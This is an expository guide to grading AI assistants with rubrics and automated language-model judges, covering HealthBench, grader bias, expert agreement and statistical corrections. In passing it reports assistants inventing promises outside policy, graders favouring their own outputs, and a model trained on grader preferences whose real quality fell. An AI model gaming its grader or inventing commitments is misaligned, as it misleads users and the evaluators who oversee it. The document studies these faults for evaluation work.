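The passenger from Lisbon has their child's medicine in a checked suitcase. The assistant apologises warmly and offers a refund or a seat on the 6:30 flight. It correctly says that this flight reaches Oslo before noon, and it explains where to collect the suitcase. However, it omits the hotel room and promises €600 in compensation, which the policy doesn't provide.

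| Criterion | Points | Met? | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers both a refund and a seat on another flight | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| States correctly whether the new flight arrives by noon | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains where to collect the medicine, or asks whether the child needs it tonight | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Mentions the hotel room | +2 | No | 0 |
| Invents a rule or makes a promise outside the policy | −8 | Yes | −8 |

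The score is 5/15, or 0.33. Without the false promise it would have been 13/15, or 0.87. A curt but accurate reply that met only the first two criteria would score 9/15, or 0.60, which is higher than the fluent, false one. The order would reverse if the penalty were two points instead of eight, because the false reply would then score 0.73.

*EvidenceAgentBench* sets finely graded penalties for such faults. An agent loses four points for citing an irrelevant source as support, three for sounding much more certain than the underlying research, and two for refusing a harmless question. These values come from the author's draft, which physicians were still reviewing.

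A reply that only invented a rule would score −8/15. HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and raises only the final average to zero if it is negative. If evaluators raised each negative score to zero, a harmful reply would lower an assistant's average no more than an empty one.

#### Mandatory and optional criteria

The airline has set strict limits on some failures, so it should make the corresponding criteria mandatory. A reply that misses one then fails, whatever its other points. Two of the medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* reruns work this way. In PhysicianBench an agent must pass every checkpoint in a case, and in CHI-Bench it must pass both the workflow checks and the rubric.

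Mandatory criteria guard against deducting too few points for a serious error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an exam committee failed three AI-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated grader gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The study did not test whether mandatory criteria would have helped, and a grader can't apply them to an error it fails to spot.

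Making every criterion mandatory would be a mistake, because the pass rate would then depend heavily on how many criteria the author wrote. An assistant that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of five criteria in 77% of replies but all of twenty in only 36%. In the Lisbon case, the ban on invented promises could become mandatory while the hotel room stayed optional.

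#### Criteria that don't apply

Parts of a rubric do not apply to some good answers. Suppose an assistant must decide whether a refund is due, and the policy is unclear about a booking with a second airline, so either decision is defensible. The rubric gives four points for deciding and six for arranging the payment. An assistant that decides against a refund has no payment to arrange. If the grader counts those six points as missed, the assistant gets 4/10 for a sound decision. If the grader leaves them out, it gets full marks for less work than an assistant that grants the refund.

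Nagl uses an example with the same numbers to argue that each route needs its own criteria, with comparable chances to earn points. The airline could give the six points on the second route for explaining the refusal and finding the passenger another flight. A person should review answers that take a route nobody foresaw. If that person changes the rubric, the airline has to regrade every earlier reply under the new version.

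Experts spent about three hours on each task and its rubric in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's review. At that rate, the airline's 100 tasks would take about 300 hours.

### How HealthBench uses rubrics

HealthBench applied this method on a much larger scale in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write its 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

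Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about insulin. An answer can earn five points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, seven for covering safety monitoring, six for addressing her fear and four for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses eight points if it makes up clinical information and two if it is too technical. An answer that earned all 22 positive points but made up clinical information would score 14/22, or 0.64.

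Such scores can differ sharply from exam results. In tests for the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first among the general-purpose models on a set of difficult multiple-choice medical questions, with 71.3%, but scored only 23.1 out of 100 on the hardest HealthBench conversations.

Physicians again wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, and physicians then reviewed the material in several stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The scoring rule is the same, but OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader and added a correction for length.

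#### The length penalty

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, while only 8% concern the quality of communication, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it say more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges this and reports scores that correct for it. For HealthBench Professional, the rule is:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

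OpenAI deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points at the same rate for shorter ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, which reduced its score from 64.1 to 60.5. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

OpenAI now applies the correction to the older HealthBench as well, at 2.99 points for every 500 characters, and there it changes the order of the models:

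| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Of the eight OpenAI models in the system card, GPT-5.1 ranks first on the raw score and last on the adjusted one, so readers need to know which score they are looking at. The KMed team reports raw scores and used a different grader. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol in thinking mode 66.5 on HealthBench Professional, six points above OpenAI's adjusted score.

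The length correction is crude because it deducts as much for a vital warning as for padding of the same length. If the bonus for short answers continues down to zero characters, an empty answer would gain 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional. Still, some correction is probably better than none, since the rubric doesn't otherwise account for the reader's time. The airline would need its own numbers, because 2,000 characters is a long message to read on a phone at an airport.

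#### How far the physicians agree

The rubrics come from physicians, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets them. To study this, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria, which cover important behaviour on which physicians had broadly agreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the automated grader. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each case being one criterion applied to one answer.

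The physicians' verdicts were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, but chance alone could produce much of that agreement because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, if every case is treated as having two graders (94% do). *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for the same physicians on macro F1, a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and also has a maximum of 1.

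Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is therefore a fairly low standard for an automated grader. These figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria, and physicians might disagree more about the thousands of criteria that each apply to a single conversation.

### What makes a rubric work

Experts' time is expensive, so it matters which parts of a rubric improve grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. For 12 questions, Lin removed parts of the grading guidance and had the models regrade the same answers.

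Lin measured agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from differences between graders (the intraclass correlation):

| Guidance for the grader | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well sharply reduced agreement and raised scores by 7.4 points out of 100. The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the score differences between answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

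Lin's finding that an official answer makes criteria redundant rests on only nine of the twelve questions, because the other three were essays for which the examiners publish no official answer. On the essays, the six sets of answers got nearly the same marks whatever guidance the graders had, even on a 26-level scale. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to judge prose. Lin could not tell which without human raters. The 0.888 figure therefore measures only how far the models agreed with one another, and they could also agree if they shared a mistake.

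Comparisons between AI and human graders give more support for using criteria. In *GradeLegal* (2026), Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues had GPT-5 grade German law exams. According to Nagl, a grading scheme improved its agreement with the human graders more than a sample solution did, and both together worked best. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions reduced GPT-5.1's agreement, and the study covered only 87 scripts.

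The two results may be compatible. With an official answer, a grader knows what is right, which may be enough for a short exam question. But a long legal opinion can be partly right in dozens of ways, and the sample solution doesn't include how many points each part is worth. The airline should therefore first write down the correct facts for every test message, such as the refund due, the passenger's options and the next available flight. It can then use detailed criteria only for the parts of a reply that deserve partial credit or have no correct answer.

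#### Rubrics written by models

Language models can draft rubrics in seconds, but the drafts are not yet good enough to use alone. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers that people had already judged, and asked automated graders to pick the better answer in each pair. Graders that first wrote their own rubric were right about 58% of the time. Graders using rubrics written by people were about 27 percentage points more accurate. Having the models do more work on their own rubrics brought diminishing returns.

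The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but missed what the instructions only implied. In the airline example, such a rubric would check the refund and the flight time, which the passenger mentioned, but not the hotel room, which she didn't know about.

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that would mislead a superficial grader, such as those where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident. This selection explains part of the gap's size, and ordinary pairs would probably produce a smaller gap.

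Basing criteria on answers from several sources may reduce the bias towards one way of answering. To train its medical model, the KMed team had another model read answers from four models and then write criteria. The instructions ruled out any criterion that required an answer to resemble one of the four. The airline could base its criteria on replies from four experienced staff and have a fifth approve them.

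#### Criteria that divide graders

Better wording of the criteria reduces disagreement less than one might hope. Borgohain and Mariathas found that criteria calling for a value judgement divided physicians slightly more often than factual ones, but this distinction explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement, while which criterion was being scored explained 4% to 7%. Physicians disagreed more on some kinds of criteria than others, splitting on 30.0% of cases about whether an answer sought missing context, compared with 19.2% of those about whether it expressed the right degree of uncertainty.

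Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of criterion and answer. A criterion such as "Advises the patient to seek urgent care" may seem clear until a grader has to decide whether "consider calling your doctor today" meets it. The airline would find such borderline cases by trying its criteria on a batch of real replies, and could then settle them with examples before the test begins.

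### Whether judgement fits into criteria

Many experts doubt that a list written in advance can capture good work at all. Nagl accepts that some legal qualities, such as judgement, the weighing of arguments and persuasiveness, may be hard to capture this way. They depend on how the parts of an answer fit together. A reply to the Lisbon passenger could meet every positive criterion and still read like a form letter to a frightened parent. Another reply could omit the hotel because the assistant had found a flight leaving in an hour, and a sensible supervisor would prefer that reply.

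JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark in the same review, provides the best evidence for this view. A model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers assessed them. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. When they used rubrics, the correlation was 0.15, and they agreed with one another only moderately. An automated grader also did better with pairs (0.38) than with the rubric (0.20).

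Nagl, who develops rubric graders and says this may bias the review, replies that the test suited paired comparison. The researchers created the three levels by prompting, so a better answer was better in every respect. Real answers tend to have different strengths. One reply may find the better flight while another explains the policy correctly, and an overall impression hides that trade-off. Nobody had checked the rubrics against answers of known quality, so the rubrics may have been poor.

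Overall impressions are also unreliable. In a 1968 experiment, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58. In a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale, graders' marks for the same script differed by 5.25 points in a group without a points scheme and by 2.94 in a group with one.

Paired comparison alone is also not enough for a benchmark. It ranks answers without giving reasons, and an answer's rank can change when the other answers do. A top rank also doesn't show that an assistant is reliable, because one will come first even if every supplier's assistant invents promises.

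A compromise is to keep the rubric but reserve a small part of the score for overall judgement. Nagl suggests up to a tenth of the points, awarded only with a written reason. The airline could also use the rubric to decide which assistants are acceptable, then compare those in pairs to choose one. On four American law exams, a grader that compared answers in pairs using the professor's rubric did about as well as one that only applied the rubric. Scores that combine a rubric with overall judgement still need testing.

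The objection is convincing against any claim that a rubric score measures overall quality, and JudgmentBench suggests how much such a score can miss. But the objection is weak against using a rubric to check whether a reply states the policy correctly. The airline's main decision is whether to let the assistant issue refunds on its own, and that depends mostly on checks of this kind.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

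The airline should find out why its experts disagree before it settles the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas compared conversations using labels that physicians had agreed on in a separate exercise. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They split on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it easier to agree that the evidence is unclear than to agree on how to respond to incomplete information.

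Adding the missing facts to the task would therefore be an easy improvement, but it would not have removed most of the disagreement, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation. It can also remove what the task is meant to test. If a passenger leaves out her booking code, the assistant should ask for it, and the airline wants to measure whether it does. In that case the task should leave the code out and the criterion should reward asking.

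Some disagreement is random, and averaging more graders' scores reduces it. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). A single law professor had a reliability of 0.58, so the average of three would reach 0.81 and the average of all 17 would reach 0.96, which is the figure the experiment found. Nobody knows how much of the physicians' disagreement is random, because none of them graded the same case twice.

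Averaging raters' scores isn't useful when they disagree for good reasons. Suppose five experienced staff members review a reply that refunds the family and recommends a competitor's earlier flight. Three think it served the passenger well, and two think the assistant should have tried harder to rebook her. If the policy doesn't cover this choice, neither group is wrong.

Under German law, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though a weakly argued one may earn fewer points. The airline could likewise accept either reply and give points for how well it carries out the chosen course. If managers care which course the assistant takes, they should say so in the specification and not leave the decision to the grader.

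If the airline can't resolve the question before the test, it should record all five experts' verdicts, not just the majority's. Suppose the disputed criterion is worth 4 points out of 15 and the reply earns 9 on the others. The score is then 0.87 according to three experts and 0.60 according to two. Reporting both scores lets a buyer see whether an assistant was wrong or merely sided with the minority. Borgohain and Mariathas want benchmarks to preserve this distinction.

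These records matter more when grading is automated, because automated graders may reproduce only the majority's view. In a study of Thai bar exams that Nagl reviews, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 automated graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading.

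## Checking and correcting an automated grader

Grading by hand becomes expensive. If the airline runs 1,000 messages five times each, it has 5,000 replies to score. In a report from the research organisation RAND, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) paid people about $300 each to grade 47 school essays over five hours. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for 19 cents.

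An automated grader is a language model with a grading prompt. The airline's prompt would contain the passenger's message, the booking record, the policy, the assistant's reply and the rubric, with instructions to mark each criterion "met" or "not met", usually with a reason. Some graders grade one reply at a time, while others compare several and choose the best or rank them.

### How automated graders err

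Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of replies, but a systematic preference doesn't, and it can put the wrong supplier first.

One such preference is for longer answers, beyond any reward for length in the rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some graders still gave the answers high scores. The airline could run the same check cheaply by showing its grader long replies written for other passengers.

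A grader that compares two answers may also favour an answer because of its position. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models on pairs of answers shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would change it only half the time, so the models must have been following position, and they chose the first answer 78% of the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons and discards any real preference in the reversed pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias.

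The best current evidence of bias in automated graders is that models favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The models' names were already hidden, so hiding them does not remove the bias, and revealing them slightly weakened it.

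Familiarity may explain much of why graders favour their own model family. The models that Awuni and colleagues tested never judged their own answers, but they still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other graders gave it. They also found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This association doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it grades. Ansari and colleagues compared models with other models and not with physicians, so their results don't show which grader was right.

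Other studies found less bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of favouritism among its graders. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma grader slightly favoured its own family, by 3.8 points, as did a Llama grader, by 2.6 points, while a Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own. Since the bias varies so much, the airline should choose a grader from a family that neither supplier uses, or use several graders from different families.

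Most of the evidence on leniency comes from striking cases. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, a business the country had banned in 2021. Leading models gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections. When the graders had to write down background knowledge of the field before scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave 9.9. One chosen example doesn't establish how common such errors are, but it is another reason to give the grader the correct facts for each message.

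Finally, developers can train a system, deliberately or not, to write answers that the grader scores highly. In a preliminary experiment, Song and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary graders' preferences. Its true quality, which they estimated automatically and without human ratings, peaked after 400 training steps and then fell. With preferences from graders that had first written out relevant knowledge of the field, quality held up until step 1,200.

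### Checking the grader against experts

To estimate how much its grader errs, the airline should have experts grade a random sample of the replies that the score will cover. A sample of difficult cases is good for finding faults but gives a misleading error rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested a scorer that detects unsupported claims. The scorer's F1, a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916 on a balanced sample and 0.669 on a sample with a larger share of hard cases.

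The experts should grade without seeing the grader's verdict or the supplier's name. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the automated verdict on the form people filled in, and acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards the verdict. At least two experts should grade each reply independently, so that the airline can also see how far the experts agree with each other.

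#### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of replies on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict, but it can greatly overstate how good the grader is. If an expert passes 90% of the assistant's replies, a useless grader that passes everything would still agree with the expert 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

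Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its pass rate but chose which replies to pass at random. For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. If the grader and the expert each pass 90% of replies, chance agreement is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), and actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.44.

Human graders don't always agree closely with each other. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two language researchers agreed on 66.5% of 400 comparisons, for a kappa of 0.48. The airline should therefore compare the grader's kappa with the kappa between the experts on the same replies.

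For scores on a scale, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Lin used to see how much of the variation in exam scores came from the answers themselves. Suppose an expert gives three replies 4, 6 and 8 points, and the grader gives them 6, 8 and 10. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the scores rise together. The version of the ICC that measures absolute agreement is only 0.67 because the grader's scores are always two points too high. Another version ignores constant differences and would also give 1, so a report should state which version it uses. The extra points hardly matter when the airline ranks two suppliers, provided that both get the same number, but they matter a great deal when a reply needs 7 points to pass.

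Graders can also agree more closely on how models rank than on the quality of individual answers. Song and colleagues had three leading models score each of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The graders ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.72 and the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.67. A grader can therefore be good enough for the airline to rank suppliers but not to decide which replies need correcting.

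#### Looking at the errors by type

The airline should calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each requirement, language and supplier, because a single agreement figure doesn't show whether the grader passes bad replies or fails good ones. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The airline should also read the replies that the grader misjudged.

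Crayton's study shows why the breakdown is necessary. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up messages that pressured them in different ways. Despite the F1 of 0.916, the scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% after one type of message to 33.3% after another. With 48 answers of each type, chance could explain part of that range. In a larger and more convincing comparison on matched cases, the scorer measured a rise of 9.3 percentage points in unsupported claims under one form of pressure, while the reference rater measured a rise of 2.3 points, which could have been chance. The reference rater was another language model, so the study measures disagreement between machines, not error against human judgement.

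The airline has to repeat the check when the grader, its prompt or the assistant being tested changes. A new grader takes little work to check, because the airline can run it on replies that experts have already graded. If the assistant changes, experts have to grade a sample of its new replies.

### Whether to split the rubric

RAND's report compares five ways of using the same kind of grader:

- Single rubric: the model receives the whole rubric and scores the answer in one step.
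- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the model judges each item on a list separately, and a program adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a model splits a general rubric into weighted criteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

Dev and colleagues tested these methods with five models on four expert-graded datasets. PERSUADE contains school essays, BioTAQ contains answers to specialised biology questions, TwistDNA contains records of agents trying to order DNA, and HarmBench contains responses to harmful requests. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale. "Split" means decomposition for the essays and HarmBench, and the list of items for the two biology datasets.

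| Dataset | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere, though its only clear advantage on PERSUADE was over prompt optimisation, and the differences on BioTAQ are too small to matter. RAND's headline result, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error with a single rubric, shows the benefit of a better model, because it compares GPT-4.1 and similar models with weaker graders that received the same rubric. It covers only TwistDNA (about 9 points) and HarmBench (21 to 25). The table gives the evidence for a simpler method.

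The comparison with people is also limited. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than non-experts' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on BioTAQ, the biology dataset, where the difference could easily be chance. Only three people graded each dataset, administrative assistants for the essays and research assistants with at most introductory biology for BioTAQ. RAND calculated that the study was too small to reliably detect differences of this size. The study also can't show that GPT-4.1 grades as well as an expert, because the experts' scores were treated as the correct ones.

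Google Research reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with RubricsTree, a system for grading answers to personal health questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with medical experts to turn 4,000 real queries into more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new question, a model selects the relevant ones. The results agreed with a separate panel of six experts far better than an existing method that scored answers against general principles. The ICC was 0.876 against 0.291, and kappa was 0.787 against 0.431. (The ICC here is of the type that normally ignores constant differences.)

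Several differences between the studies may explain why their results seem to conflict. The most important is probably who wrote the criteria. Experts wrote Google's criteria. For RAND's, OpenAI's o4-mini split the rubrics, and a program tuned the weights on synthetic examples. Earlier evidence from RubricBench also favours criteria written by people.

The two studies also had different starting points. RAND's single rubrics already contained detailed expert guidance, including a list of required points for each biology question, so splitting them added little information, whereas Google replaced broad principles with specific facts to check. The essay experts had also given one overall score from 1 to 6, and there is no particular reason to expect a sum of separate criteria to match it.

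Weaker models may gain more from splitting the grading into separate items. On BioTAQ, using a list of items reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% of the scale, while GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the list. Haiku could probably handle one question at a time but not twenty at once.

Neither study tested the other's method, and Google was evaluating its own system. The airline's safest course is to have experienced staff write specific criteria, give the grader all of them in one prompt, and split them into separate prompts only if that brings its verdicts closer to the experts' on a labelled sample.

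### Agreement that comes from a shared form

Part of RubricsTree's advantage may come from having the experts and the grader use the same list of criteria. Its kappa measures agreement on each criterion, which suggests that the experts filled in the same yes-or-no list as the grader. Two graders using the same list are likely to agree more, whether or not the list captures what makes an answer good.

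Song and colleagues measured this effect among automated graders in March 2026. When three models each wrote their own rubric for a task, their scores had an average correlation of 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.62 when all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but wrote their own criteria under them. Sharing a complete rubric did not consistently raise it further. Because the rise is about 62% of the final correlation, Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared headings.

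They call much of this consensus an illusion, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Graders with different rubrics are partly answering different questions, so we should expect them to disagree. A shared form may get them to answer the same question, which is the purpose of a standard. The experiment covered writing tasks by two models and had no human scores, so it can't show whether the graders became more or less accurate as they converged.

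But it does weaken the common argument that a score must be right because three graders agree on it. The airline can test its own rubric by having experienced staff judge some replies without it, answering only whether they would send each one. If they reject many replies that score well on the rubric, the rubric is missing something, however closely the graders agree.

### Correcting the score

Once the airline knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

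The grader passes two kinds of replies: good ones that it recognises and bad ones that it misses. The pass rate it reports is therefore:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

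true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of 100 replies are good. It passes 45 of the 50 good replies and 15 of the 50 bad ones, so the measured pass rate is 60%. The formula gives the true rate: (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5.

If 90 of the 100 replies are good, the grader passes 81 of them and three of the ten bad ones, for a reported success rate of 84%. It therefore overstates the weak assistant's success rate and understates the strong one's, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 24. Its errors cancel out only when the true rate is 75%.

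The correction fixes the average but doesn't reveal which replies the grader got wrong. It also adds uncertainty, because the airline has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of expert labels. Lee and colleagues give a simple formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The grader has scored n replies, and experts have labelled m₁ replies as good and m₀ as bad. If the grader has scored 1,000 replies with an observed rate of 60%, and experts have labelled 100 replies as good and 100 as bad, the variance is 0.00275. The 95% interval is t plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 40% to 60%.

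Grading more replies would barely narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would be about 41% to 59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Labelling equal numbers of good and bad replies can also take a lot of expert time. If only one reply in ten is bad, experts have to read about 1,000 to find 100 bad ones.

#### Whether the grader is worth using

The airline could instead ignore the grader and use the experts' 200 verdicts directly. It could also use prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled replies from the grader's score on all the others. For example, if the grader passes 61% of the labelled replies and the experts pass 51%, the airline subtracts ten percentage points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction.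 A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the grader when its verdicts predict the experts' verdicts poorly.

For the same grader and a true rate of 50%, the published formulas give these approximate intervals:

| Method | Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader, uncorrected | 1,000 graded replies | 57% to 63% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 1,000 graded replies and 200 labels | 40% to 60% |
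| Experts alone | 200 labels | 43% to 57% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,000 graded replies and 200 labels | 43% to 57% |
| PPI++ | 1,000 graded replies and 200 labels | 44% to 56% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that misses the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the experts' judgements alone, and PPI++ is slightly more precise. At a true rate of 50%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be more precise than those judgements alone. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers, was accurate enough for this. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another test of general instructions.

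Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity and specificity correction because it still works when the share of good replies changes. If the airline labelled replies in March and its assistant had improved by August, prediction-powered inference with the March labels would give a biased result. The correction would not, as long as the grader's error rates on good replies and on bad replies had stayed the same. When the airline can label a fresh random sample for each test, PPI++ is the better choice.

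### When the correction fails

That condition often fails when the airline compares two suppliers. Suppose both assistants handle half of their cases correctly. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but a specificity of 0.7 for the first assistant, whose mistakes are fluent, and 0.9 for the second, whose mistakes are obvious. The grader therefore reports scores of 60% and 50%. If the airline applies the first assistant's error rates to both, the corrected scores are 50% and 33%. The correction has increased the apparent gap between two equal assistants from 10 points to 17.

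*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. A correction that assumed each grader had the same error rates on both models widened the gap to 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other, and neither interval included zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points.

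The two graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for one grader and 0.18 for the other, where 0 is no better than chance. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, and making a weaker claim when J is low or the difference is large. The correction can still mislead when these checks look reasonable. This happened on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied but the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind.

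The airline therefore needs separate labels for each supplier, which doubles the experts' work. Each set also has to be large enough. Crayton tried to correct a comparison using 48 labelled answers for each type of message and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based an estimate of specificity on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

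The grader's errors can also vary with the length or style of a reply. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long replies, correcting each group's results and then combining them, though this again requires more labels.

More labels don't help if the experts disagree about what a good reply is. Sensitivity and specificity require each reply to be either good or bad, and Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. These assumptions are reasonable for the refund amount, but not for a reply that recommends a competitor's flight, which three of the airline's five experts accept and two reject. The grader's specificity, and therefore the estimated "true" rate, would depend on whether the majority or the minority was treated as correct. The airline could instead use prediction-powered inference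 to estimate the average share of experts who would accept a reply, because this method needs only an average expert score, not a verdict of good or bad.

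## Stating how certain the result is

Suppose the airline runs its assistant five times on each of 200 messages, every grade is correct, and 80% of the runs succeed. The airline still can't promise that the assistant will handle 80% of next month's messages, because those might be easier or harder than the 200 in the test. It has to work out how far the true success rate could be from 80%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

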